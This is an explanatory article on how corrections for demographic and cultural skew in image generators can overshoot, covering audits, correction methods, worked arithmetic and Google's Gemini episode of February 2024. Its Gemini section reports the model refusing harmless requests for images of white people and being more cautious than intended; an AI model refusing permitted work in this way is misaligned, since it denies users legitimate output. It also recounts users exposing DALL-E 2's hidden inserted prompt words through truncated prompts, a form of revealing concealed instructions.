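# Inverted bias in image generators: when correcting one demographic or cultural skew produces the opposite one

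## What is inverted bias, and which skew were the corrections meant to remove?

An image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. In the summer of 2024, researchers used three of these systems to generate 300 pictures each of a doctor who treats critically ill adults. Women make up 27.3% of such doctors in the United States, but they made up 9.3% of the doctors in Midjourney 6.0's pictures and 78.3% of those in pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

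Choi, Chung and Sun (2026) reported these figures in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* but could not establish why the two generators err in opposite directions. Midjourney's error is the familiar kind. The first audits of image generators found that vague requests produced mostly men, mostly white people, and places that looked like the United States. Developers then tried to correct that skew. Inverted bias occurs when a correction leaves a skew in the opposite direction.

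Stating this exactly takes two numbers. Let p be a group's share in the images, and t its share in the target, meaning the distribution that a correction aims at or that an audit uses for comparison. The signed gap is

g = p − t

A negative gap means that the group appears too seldom, a positive one that it appears too often. An inversion is a change of sign after a correction. Had a correction raised Midjourney's share of women from 9.3% to 20%, the gap would have shrunk and nothing would have inverted. For the critical care doctors, the gaps for women are these, in percentage points:

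| Generator | Women, adult care | Gap (target 27.3%) | Women, children's care | Gap (target 49.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 78.3% | +51.0 | 77.3% | +27.7 |
| Midjourney 6.0 | 9.3% | −18.0 | 20.7% | −28.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 19.7% | −7.6 | 60.3% | +10.7 |

Shares add up to 100% in both the images and the target, so the gaps of all groups add up to zero, and a surplus of 51 points for women is a deficit of 51 points for men. The sign also depends on the target, and which target is right is disputed. In Stable Diffusion's images of children's critical care, women's 60.3% share is above their share of established specialists but slightly below their share of trainees (65.2%). *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) subtracts the other way round, so a positive number there means too few women.

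A generator has a separate gap for each group and each prompt, and these gaps can point in different directions. *Generative AI in Medicine*, a study of 19 medical specialties, found that one generator drew significantly too many women in seven specialties and too few in six, including the three largest.

Whether DALL-E 3's surplus of women counts as an inversion depends on the skew that came before it. An earlier study of the same profession found too few women in images from its predecessor, DALL-E 2, which suggests that the skew reversed. But that study also found too many women in images from Midjourney 6.0, while Choi and colleagues found too few in images from the same version. Differences in prompts or comparison data can evidently reverse the measured skew without any correction to the model. OpenAI has not published enough about DALL-E 3 to settle the cause, and Choi and colleagues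 list both a deliberate fairness adjustment and unrepresentative training data as possible causes. Because a generated face has no true gender, the two people who sorted the images recorded perceived gender. Their agreement on the DALL-E 3 images was moderate, but their disagreements are unlikely to explain a 51-point gap.

"Inverted bias" is not a settled term, and most writers call it overcorrection. Related terms are also used loosely. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, complain that researchers often conflate bias, a measured disparity, with fairness, a goal. Their list of six kinds of bias does not include skew produced by a correction.

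### Three forms

The critical care doctors are an example of reversed proportions. The prompt doesn't specify gender and some mix of genders is plausible, but the mix is skewed in the opposite direction from the original bias.

A correction can also add variety that the prompt rules out. Only a baptised man can become pope, so the target share of women among popes is zero, and even one image of a woman produces a positive gap. The gap hasn't changed sign, because the uncorrected generator had none on this prompt, but a correction meant for prompts like "doctor" has created a new skew. Google's Gemini became the best-known example in February 2024, when it generated racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) call this fault over-diversification and test for it with 60 prompts, 40 of which fix a gender or a race. Of the nine generators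 they tested, only Adobe's Firefly showed a marked tendency to add people whom the prompt ruled out. The more common problem was too little variety on prompts that left gender and race open.

In the remaining form, one cultural stereotype replaces another, and the signed gap is of little help in detecting it. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, asked Stable Diffusion for an African man and his house and got a simple or broken-down building. When they added "wealthy" to the prompt, the man appeared in a Western suit, but the house stayed the same. Counting people doesn't reveal the problem, because the prompt called for an African man and the picture contains one. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) documents something similar in image editors, which are programs that alter an existing picture on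 request. When asked to move a scene to another country, they tend to shift the colours and add generic props, and they often leave the original person in place.

### How a generator comes to have a default

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion, the open model that most of the early audits examined, learned from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion images with accompanying text. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it can produce pictures that fit their captions. The model is given no definition of "doctor", so it learns to associate the word with whatever recurs in pictures of doctors, such as a white coat, a stethoscope and, if most of the pictures show men, a man's face.

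A text encoder first converts the user's prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Expressions with related meanings get similar vectors. A second network then starts from random noise and, guided by the vector, removes a little of it at each step until a compressed version of an image remains. A decoder expands this into pixels.

No prompt specifies every detail of a picture. Ferreira (2025) explains in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* that the system fills in the rest with what it estimates to be the most likely continuation. A photograph of a doctor, for example, shows sex, age and skin colour even if the prompt doesn't mention them. So an under-specified prompt, one that leaves open who the picture shows or where it is set, returns the most common associations in the training data. A generator's default is what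 it draws most often in such cases.

If generators sampled in strict proportion to their data, a three-to-one majority in the captions would come out as three to one in the images. Often the result is more extreme. Smith and colleagues cite a test in which "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the engineers in the training set. They attribute this to sharpening: training rewards the network for good average guesses, and it drifts towards the most probable type. Writing d for a group's share in the training data, the signed gap splits in two:

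p − t = (p − d) + (d − t)

Against a target of one half, the gap for engineers is −40 points. The data already contained −25 of those points, and the model added the other −15. Rebalancing the data directly addresses only the −25.

Other parts of the system can add to the skew. According to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #4*, CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion, tends to treat images labeled white, middle-aged and male as the norm, and OpenAI found that filtering the training data for DALL-E 2 could make bias worse. Smith and colleagues suspect the compression step too, since it may discard details of skin tones and dress that were rare in training, but they infer this from the system's design and report no measurements.

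Ferreira describes the outcome using the sociological terms "unmarked" and "marked". A white man in a professional setting is unmarked, meaning that people accept him as the norm without comment, while a woman or a person of colour in the same role is marked. A generator that has learned this pattern leaves marked groups out of generic scenes and exaggerates their distinguishing features when a prompt names them.

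An image generator can keep its default skew despite a correction. Ferreira had ChatGPT-4o write short stories about judges and pastors with no demographic details, then had DALL-E 3 illustrate them. All 20 judges and all 20 pastors came out as white men, and women and non-white people appeared mostly in the background. Within weeks of this test, the same generator drew 78% of critical care doctors as women in response to a one-sentence request. Ferreira guesses that the longer prompts bypassed OpenAI's diversity measures. The samples are small and one person coded them, but neither contained an exception.

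### The skew in the founding audits

Bianchi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten occupations, and generated 100 images for each. To classify a face, they compared its CLIP vector with average vectors for photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. By that measure, 99% of the software developers were white, against 56% in the US workforce. Every flight attendant was classified as a woman, though women hold only a slight majority of those jobs. The male skew in technical work has lasted, with programmers still 97–100% male in images from the open models that *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) covers.

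The generator's images of cooks followed the prestige of the job rather than its actual demographics, which suggests that the generator did not merely mirror society. White people make up a larger share of cooks than of chefs in the United States, yet most of the cooks in the images were non-white.

The same team also generated pictures of household objects, such as "a kitchen" or "a front door", first with no location in the prompt, then with North America, Asia or Africa added. The pictures with no location most resembled the North American ones for 96% of kitchens, 99% of front doors and all of the backyards. Europe was not among the options, so the test cannot distinguish an American default from a broadly Western one.

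Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, asked 540 participants in 27 countries to rate from 1 to 5 how well generated images reflected their surroundings. The images came from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion and showed ten common things, such as a house, a wedding or a road. With no country in the prompt, the average rating was 2.39. The United States scored highest, at 3.35, and Greece and Japan scored lowest, at about 1.9. Adding the participant's country to the prompt raised the average to 3.49, so the generators could depict other places to some extent but did not do so unless asked.

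India came second, at about 3.2, while Germany and France scored below Brazil and South Africa. Scores did not correlate with income per head but correlated fairly strongly with population (0.64), which Basu and colleagues think may reflect how many training images come from populous countries. On this evidence, the so-called "Western default" resembles the United States much more than Western Europe. *Exposing Blindspots* found a similar pattern when it tested five newer open models on six countries. Images from prompts that named no country were closest to those for the United States, and often close to those for India too. Basu and colleagues approached residents of 88 countries, but South Africa was the only African country that yielded enough responses.

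*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) is the reference point for skew in images of people. The study used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 images for each of 136 prompts, starting from "a front-facing photo of a person" and adding genders, continents and countries. It then scored the similarity between sets of images, with a score near 1 meaning that their vectors were nearly identical. Images of a "person" scored 0.64 with those of a "man", 0.59 with "woman" and 0.41 with "person of nonbinary gender". They scored 0.71 with images of a person from Europe and 0.41 with those of a person from Africa. Among countries, the United States scored highest (0.77) and Papua New Guinea lowest (0.31).

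These scores are similarities, not shares, so they yield no signed gap. The distance between "man" and "woman" is small, and the geographical contrast is much wider. The authors used CLIP to compute the scores even though it is also a component of the generator. They defend this choice by arguing that CLIP reveals the associations the generator itself uses. They also sorted image pairs by hand, and the results agreed well with the scores.

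### Why people objected

The complaint was partly that the images were inaccurate. Ghosh and Caliskan point out that light-skinned Western men are less than a quarter of humanity, yet a system with millions of users presented them as the default person. Its pictures of Oceania overrepresented people from Australia and New Zealand at the expense of the Indigenous population. Bianchi and colleagues object that such images seem neutral. When the word "kitchen" alone produces an American kitchen, the image hides the fact that anyone chose a viewpoint.

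Critics were also concerned about the effects of skewed images. Bianchi and colleagues cite psychology research that links repeated exposure to stereotyped images with discrimination and hostility, and an experiment in which Black students did worse in exams under the pressure of a stereotype about their group. None of that work used generated images. For more direct evidence, a later study by Sim, Brigham and colleagues, *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, put 1,881 participants through simulated sessions with an image generator and concluded that skewed output can affect the biases people hold without endorsing them. Basu and colleagues also worry that because developers use generated images to enlarge training sets, one generation of models will pass its defaults on to the next.

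Critics objected to sexualised depictions as well as underrepresentation. When Ghosh and Caliskan named a nationality in the prompt, a detector of sexualised images gave pictures of women from Venezuela an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.16 for women from the United Kingdom. Generating more pictures of Venezuelan women would not have fixed this problem, and might have made it worse.

OpenAI's first correction changed how often different groups appeared in images. In 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced that prompts describing a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter", would now yield people who better reflected the diversity of the world's population. Choi and colleagues instead compared images with the makeup of the US profession. If DALL-E 3 inherited OpenAI's target, part of the skew they measured comes from the difference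 in targets. Of its adult critical care doctors, 90% were non-white, which is far above the 45.6% in the US profession but much less remarkable for the world as a whole. The difference in targets would not fully explain the surplus of women, which falls from 51 percentage points to 28 against a target of one half.

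## How do developers correct a skewed generator, and how does a correction overshoot?

A developer can intervene at several points between the training data and the picture. Changing the data requires retraining the model. Changing the user's prompt takes little compute and works on a model that is already trained, and OpenAI relied on it for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Researchers have also tried to steer the generator while it removes noise from the image.

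### Reweighting the training data

OpenAI found one source of skew in its safety filters. Before training DALL-E 2, it built classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. To test the filters, it trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier generator, on the full data and another on the filtered data. In a 2022 post, OpenAI reported that for the prompt "a ceo", the first copy produced more men than women and the second produced almost exclusively men.

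Filtering appeared to be the cause, because it had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. It had also set the filters to miss as few prohibited images as possible, so most of the images they discarded, about 5% of the dataset in total, broke no rule.

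Reweighting compensates for such losses without putting the removed images back. OpenAI's toy example is a dataset of half cats and half dogs. A filter that removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats leaves two cats for every dog, and counting each remaining dog picture twice during training restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered set, and gave each image the weight

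w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier puts the probability of "unfiltered" at 0.8, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the image counts four times. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier crude so that it would respond to broad categories of image rather than relearn the filters' exact rule. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their values before filtering.

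OpenAI's reweighting barely overshot because the company could directly measure its target, the unfiltered dataset. But reweighting removes only the skew that filtering added, not the skew in the original data, so a model trained this way would still draw more male than female chief executives. OpenAI called the original skew a difficult sociotechnical problem and set it aside.

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

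### Hidden words in DALL-E 2

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a correction for DALL-E 2 that left the model itself unchanged. OpenAI said only that it applied the technique "at the system level". The only result it reported was that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

That figure is a ratio of answers in an internal evaluation. OpenAI published neither the starting rate nor any group's share of the images, so the twelvefold rise could have been from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%, and nobody can calculate a signed gap from it. The figure also could not have shown an overshoot, because a generator that had stopped drawing white men altogether might still have done very well on this question.

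Users soon worked out the technique by submitting prompts that broke off mid-sentence. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and received a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A pixel-art version of the prompt produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". The system had probably added words to the end of the prompt, and the generator had painted them on the sign. When Zhang asked for a stick figure, the caption read "BLACK MALE", so the system was apparently assigning a race even to a figure with no visible race.

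When New Scientist put these examples to OpenAI for *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), a spokesperson confirmed the practice. If a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute said the secrecy made it hard for the public to judge the model. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the technique a "sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased without changing the culture behind the training data.

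In a technical parallel to Wachter's complaint, the inserted words specify a race and a gender but not the other things the generator associates with "lawyer", such as age, build or office furniture, so those details can stay skewed.

### Prompt revision in DALL-E 3

In October 2023, OpenAI described a more elaborate system for DALL-E 3. ChatGPT, running on the language model GPT-4, turned the user's request into a prompt for the image generator. It added detail to vague requests, which made the pictures more interesting and let OpenAI specify who appeared in them. OpenAI calls adding detail in this way "grounding".

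When a small group of trial users tested an early version, the people in the resulting images were mostly white, young and female. The first two skews match older complaints about image generators, but the early audits had found too many men. OpenAI does not explain the surplus of women. The images may partly reflect what the users chose to request, although OpenAI also describes the same skew as the model's default. If that skew was the default, carrying over a correction from older generators by simply adding women would have made the gender imbalance worse.

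OpenAI responded by tuning ChatGPT's instructions for rewriting prompts, so that it would describe people more diversely when the user hadn't specified their race or gender. Tests of this step examined the text of the rewritten prompts to see whether ChatGPT had added race and gender where needed, and in what proportions. Prompts can pass these tests and still produce skewed images if the image generator doesn't reliably follow the added words.

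Early versions of prompt revision also had a problem called "over-grounding", meaning that ChatGPT changed details the user had given or added some that the scene didn't need. In one example, it added a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and a young white woman with freckles to the potato citizens in a picture of tiny potato kings in a palace made of potatoes. Added words could also affect more than the person they described. When ChatGPT called an elderly man in a park "Japanese", the blurred background changed along with his face. Such additions can bring in cultural stereotypes. In a picture of two musicians, calling the guitarist "Asian" tended to make the violinist look Asian too, though "African" had no such effect.

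OpenAI compared six versions of the system. Some used the tuned instructions, and some passed the prompt through a second language model for another rewrite. The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's "idealized behavior", and are meaningful only relative to each other.

| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
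|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and the user's experience, since a second rewrite takes time. Tuning the instructions gained 3.2 points, about a fifth of the distance to the best version, so the company knowingly released a weaker correction than the best one it had. The table does not show whether the remaining errors came from too much diversity or too little. Prompts with too little lowered the score, and prompts with too much may have done so as well. OpenAI also conceded that its chosen mix of people might not match any actual country or culture.

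The correction also had gaps. OpenAI gives an example of a prompt that could bypass the diversity instructions, a request for two people who work at "The Bank of the People" and hold signs saying "we the people". This somewhat supports Ferreira's guess that his long stories about judges and pastors had bypassed the instructions too.

### Steering the model and counting the results

Researchers who work with open models can change the denoising process. At each step, the network uses the prompt to estimate which noise to remove. A steering method computes a second estimate for a phrase such as "a male person" and shifts the first estimate towards or away from it.

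He, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, put this into a feedback loop that they call iterative distribution alignment. They generate 100 images with Stable Diffusion, sort the faces into n groups with CLIP, and compare each group's share s with an equal share, 1/n. Each group has a weight a, which sets how strongly the generator steers away from it. All weights start at zero. In the first round the weight becomes s − 1/n, and in later rounds

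new a = old a + α(s − 1/n)

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The term in brackets is the signed gap against a uniform target. If men make up 74% of the images, their gap is +24 points, so the generator steers away from men and towards women by corresponding amounts.

One round of correction reduced the share of men from 74% to 48%, and a second brought it to 49%. Men had become a slight minority, but in a sample of 100 images, a share near one half varies by about five points by chance. The method also worked for skin type. On a six-step scale, where an equal share would be 16.7%, one round reduced the lightest type from 38% to 17% and raised moderate brown from 4% to 19%.

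Prompts that named an occupation were harder to balance. The share of men fell from 100% to 64% for chief executives and from 90% to 65% for politicians, and it rose from 2% to 46% for housekeepers. In all six occupations tested, the share moved toward 50% but did not reach it. A correction that measures its own output can evidently undershoot, but here it did not invert the skew.

The method is slow because the loop has to run again for every new prompt, and each run takes about 5 to 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. The balance also depends on how accurately CLIP classifies the faces, and CLIP has biases of its own.

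Many other steering methods learn a correction once and apply it widely, with uneven results. *DebFilter* (2026) reports scores for 60 occupations, with 1 as the strongest male stereotype. Magicians, pilots, mechanics and builders began between 0.98 and 1, and most of them dropped to near zero after correction. Janitors, labourers and geologists stayed at around 0.87. The low initial scores for singers and solicitors rose somewhat. *FairImagen* (2025) makes the strength of the correction adjustable through a noise setting from 0 to 1, and higher values change gender and race more strongly.

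Steering can also change parts of the picture that didn't need correcting. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "face of successful man with his house". When earlier methods changed the man's race, they often changed the house as well. This is unfortunate because Bianchi's team had already found that Stable Diffusion depicted African men with poorer houses. Park and colleagues designed their method to change the face without changing the house.

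Users of a commercial generator can't access its internal steps, but they can count the images it produces. *DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this for DALL-E 3. The user sets a quota for each group. The program tells the model which groups remain, subtracts one from the matching group's quota after each image, and removes a group from the list once its quota runs out.

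The researchers tested DALL-E 3 on 200 invented headlines about career success, such as "From School Janitor to Esteemed School Superintendent". Without intervention, it drew men for all but three headlines, and about 90% of those men were white. When the researchers supplied a list of nine races and asked the model to pick one each time, but did not count its choices, 5 of 50 people were white, 10 were Black and one was a Pacific Islander. When they did count, each race received five or six images, which is an equal split.

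Equal quotas for race produced 50 people with only medium brown skin. The program had counted labels, and DALL-E 3 could depict all nine with much the same complexion. Even when Bonna and colleagues asked for mostly light skin, the generator did not produce the four palest shades on a ten-step scale. The samples are small, as the researchers acknowledge, but they show that a correction can meet its target for one attribute while narrowing the range of another that it doesn't track.

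The spillover sometimes improved gender balance. Without counting, a direct request for equal numbers of men and women produced 56% men, while a request for racial balance that did not mention gender produced 52%.

Given a list of races, or of races and genders, DALL-E 3 often split the picture into two panels showing the person before and after success. A simple count of faces would have recorded 14 of these images as diverse because the skin tone differed between the panels, but in all 14 the successful person had the lighter skin.

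### The arithmetic of a fixed correction

An invented example shows how a correction that works on one model can overshoot on another. Suppose that a generator draws 90% white-presenting people and its developer wants 60%. The developer inserts words into a fraction q of the prompts, and 20% of the insertions name white people. If the generator always follows the inserted words, the share of white-presenting people is

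p = 0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q

Setting p to 0.6 gives q = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so the developer reaches the target by inserting words into about 43% of prompts.

A year later the developer releases a new model, trained on better data, whose default is already 60%. If nobody changes the rule, the share becomes 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.2 × 0.43, or about 43%. The new model needed no correction, and the old rule now creates a deficit of 17 points.

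A user asks for a group portrait of a past governing body whose members were all white. The model would have drawn it correctly without the correction rule, but the rule applies to each face, so only about 66% of the faces are white when all of them should be.

| Invented case | Share before correction | Target | Share after correction | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
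| Later model | 60% | 60% | 43% | −17 |
| Portrait of an all-white body | 100% | 100% | 66% | −34 |

The same rule produced all three results. It contains no information about the model's current default or the context of the request, so it can't adjust when either changes.

The general formula shows which rules carry this risk. Let r be the share of insertions that name the group, t the target, and g the signed gap before the correction. Afterwards the gap is

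(1 − q)g + q(r − t)

The first term is the old gap, reduced in proportion to the number of insertions. The second is a push that stays the same however skewed the model is. In the invented example the push is 0.43 × (20 − 60), or −17 points. This cancels what remains of the original model's gap, but it would move a model with no gap 17 points off target. Any default below 90% would overshoot.

If the insertions follow the target exactly, so that r = t, the push disappears. The correction can then shrink a gap but never reverse it, and inserting words into every under-specified prompt removes the gap, whatever the model's default. According to the spokesperson's description, DALL-E 2 came close to this design, with world population as the target. Such a system can still appear inverted to an auditor who uses a different target. It will also go wrong if it treats a prompt as under-specified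 when the facts already determine what the image should show, or if the inserted words don't have the effect their meaning suggests.

Image generators' defaults change between versions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL-E 3 with its successor, GPT-4o's built-in image generator, on prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". White people made up 90% of the individuals DALL-E 3 drew and 67% of those the newer system drew, while the share of men fell from 86% to 79%. A rule tuned to bring DALL-E 3's 90% down to 60% would bring the newer system's 67% down to about 47%. The figures include the effects of any corrections OpenAI had in place, so they are not raw defaults.

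They are also hard to reconcile with the mostly female and non-white critical care doctors that Choi's team got from DALL-E 3. The prompts, dates and methods of sorting faces all differ, and any of these might contribute to the large discrepancy.

Real systems probably make that kind of mistake less often than the invented group portrait suggests. OpenAI ran a separate test on prompts where history or the wording determines who should appear, such as "the founding fathers". The people in the images had the expected attributes 92% of the time with DALL-E 3 and 97% of the time with the newer system.

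OpenAI said in the same document that it planned further corrections after the main training, including adding more diverse examples to the later training data. Its more recent documents do not report how this went. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describe filters against prohibited content at length but have no section on demographic skew, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has adjusted its corrections for the newer models.

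### Diversity wording that pushes one way

The arithmetic assumed that generators follow the literal meaning of inserted words. *Diversity is Not a One-Way Street* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) tested a phrase for which this is untrue. Other researchers had recommended adding a reminder to the prompt, such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of skin color". Read literally, the reminder favours nobody, so it should lead to more dark-skinned people where a generator draws too few and fewer where it draws too many.

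Fraser and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that follow North American stereotypes. A wealthy person, a lawyer and a person in a suit tended to come out light-skinned, while a low-income person, a felon and a person in a basketball jersey tended to come out dark-skinned. They made 12 images per prompt with DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, with and without the reminder. All three researchers then rated each face's perceived skin colour.

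The reminder shifted the images towards darker skin, whichever way they had leaned at first. For lawyers, it changed the output of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion from predominantly light-skinned to 100% dark-skinned. For felons, Midjourney already leaned slightly towards dark skin, and the reminder strengthened that skew when it should have reduced it.

Fraser and colleagues replaced the whole reminder with "skin color" to test whether the generators were responding to the grammar. The results were similar. Their explanation is that caption writers mention what they don't expect, so they write "blue banana" but just "banana" for a yellow one. If captions mention skin colour mainly when the skin is dark, a generator learns to associate the phrase with dark skin. A search for "skin color" in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, supported this by returning mostly pictures of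 darker-skinned people.

The word "gender" has no comparable skew in the data, and early trials with gender wording were less conclusive. Searching LAION-5B for "gender" mostly returns covers of gender studies textbooks.

This was a pilot study using prompts that the researchers already knew produced biased results, so it can't show how common the problem is. A newer system that passes the reminder through a capable language model might also handle it better. But the pattern was much the same in all three generators, and the mechanism is plausible. For skin colour, the diversity wording worked as a request for darker skin.

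Words that name a group are less ambiguous, but they can shift attributes they don't mention. In *VersusDebias*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2024) cite a generator that drew significantly fewer women for "a South Asian tennis player" than for "a tennis player". They also tested PreciseDebias, a method that adds gender and race in fixed proportions, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the target, the score for race rose from 68 to 96 and the score for gender fell from 91 to 87. They had given PreciseDebias the same racial proportions they used for scoring, so the gain on race is unsurprising. The loss on gender is more informative, because the method was trying to correct gender too.

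VersusDebias instead measures each generator's output for each occupation and adds only the attributes that are too rare. It scored 95 on gender and 88 on race. This method doesn't depend on an old model's default, but it requires new measurements for every model.

### Corrections that respond to the prompt

A system can't determine from image feedback which prompts it should leave alone. Friedrich and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 to compare ways of deciding this. In the simplest, the system picks "male" or "female" at random for every image and steers the image towards it. This suits the prompt "CEO", but it will also produce images of women for "pope".

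In the more careful versions, a language model first completes a sentence about which genders and descents the person in the prompt, such as a pope, can have. It does this several times, and the majority answer determines which attributes may vary. The system then either steers only those attributes or writes them into the prompt. Writing them into the prompt worked best. It covered the most groups where the prompt left the matter open and added the fewest people whom the prompt excluded. The measures give a generator a better score for covering the possible groups but don't set proportions among them, so a surplus of women like the one among DALL-E 3's doctors would not lower the score. The approach also depends on the language model's answers being correct.

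Some corrections fail even when the prompt states a gender. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models* warns that many debiasing methods overcorrect so far that the generator no longer draws the originally dominant group. Its tests therefore include prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" alongside "a photo of a doctor".

*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction into the steering. A gate checks whether the prompt already specifies the attribute, such as gender, and if it does, the method leaves the generator alone. Otherwise, the method removes the generator's existing signal for that attribute and then adds the target signal. Removing the existing signal first should reduce the result's dependence on the model's default, which was the fixed rule's weakness in the invented example. Across four open models, the method cut the average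 gap from parity by up to 87%.

Generators are still less accurate when a prompt implies an attribute without stating it. Friedrich and colleagues observed that they do better with a word like "firewoman", which states the gender, than with "pope", where the gender depends on the rule that only men can be pope.

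## What went wrong with Google's Gemini in February 2024?

Google's image generator embarrassed the company in early 2024 with its pictures of popes, among other subjects. On 1 February, Google had added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, using a separate model called Imagen 2 to draw the pictures. The launch announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, listed filters against violent, offensive and sexually explicit images and against pictures of named people, but mentioned no measure to vary the people shown. Three weeks later, Google switched off all images of people.

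### From launch to pause

Google renamed its chatbot Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). The next day, a Reddit user posted the result of a request for a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman, which showed a woman who was not white. Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* traces the controversy to that post. On 19 February, an X user shared Gemini's pictures of women from Australia, the United States, Britain and Germany, most of whom were women of colour. A post about popes followed on 20 February and gained more than 85,000 likes in a day.

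*Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), a Washington Post report reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, describes several of the pictures. A request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man, and one for a Viking produced a non-white man and a Black woman. "A portrait of a Founding Father of America" produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial dress. The racially varied Nazi-era soldiers came from requests such as "a 1943 German Soldier", reproduced in Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024).

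Gemini also refused some requests for images of white people. A writer in UnHerd quoted a refusal that warned of "harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race", and said that Gemini did not refuse requests for other groups. Ross Douthat relayed the same complaint from users in a New York Times column, reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star. According to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024), people who asked for straight couples complained of getting gay ones.

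Nobody can calculate how often these failures happened, because the public evidence is mostly screenshots, and people share the failures that surprise them. Shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter tried six prompts that did not specify race, including requests for an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and Gemini produced white people in response. The popular claim that Gemini could not draw white people was therefore too strong.

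On 21 February, Google said that the wide range of people Gemini generated was "generally a good thing" but was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director for Gemini, wrote that Google designed its image generation to reflect its global user base. He said it would keep doing this for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, but would adjust the system for historical ones. The next morning, Google paused the generation of images of people. On 27 February, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had been "completely unacceptable" (Albergotti, 2024, *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*).

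### Google's two causes

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Google's search business, gave the company's main explanation on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to exempt cases that "should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

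The missing exemption affected what Gemini's pictures showed, and the excess caution affected whether it produced a picture, so fixing one problem would have left the other. Even with an exemption for historical subjects, Gemini could still have refused to draw "a white veterinarian with a dog", which Raghavan gave as an example of a request it should honour. It could also have stopped refusing requests and still drawn a woman as pope.

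Because of the missing exemption, Gemini added variety that the prompt ruled out, most clearly for the US founders, who were all white. Some of the other examples are less clear. According to the Anchorage Daily News, several of the cardinals then considered likely to succeed Pope Francis were Black, and archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. A Black pope is an error in a picture of a past pope but could be correct if the user asked for an imaginary one. The Native American founder's headdress is a different kind of fault because it uses a stock prop to mark his identity, much as the image editors described earlier do when they move a scene to another country.

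The refusals are harder to classify, because a refused prompt yields no image and so no signed gap. But refusals that fall mainly on one group change the mix of pictures users receive. Suppose 50 people ask for a white teacher and 50 for a Black teacher, and the system refuses 30 of the requests for a white teacher and none of the others. White teachers then make up 20 of the 70 pictures, or 29%, although they made up 50% of the requests. Lopsided refusals like these should be classified with reversed proportions. Raghavan did not say that Gemini's refusals were lopsided, only that Google had not wanted it to refuse images of any particular group.

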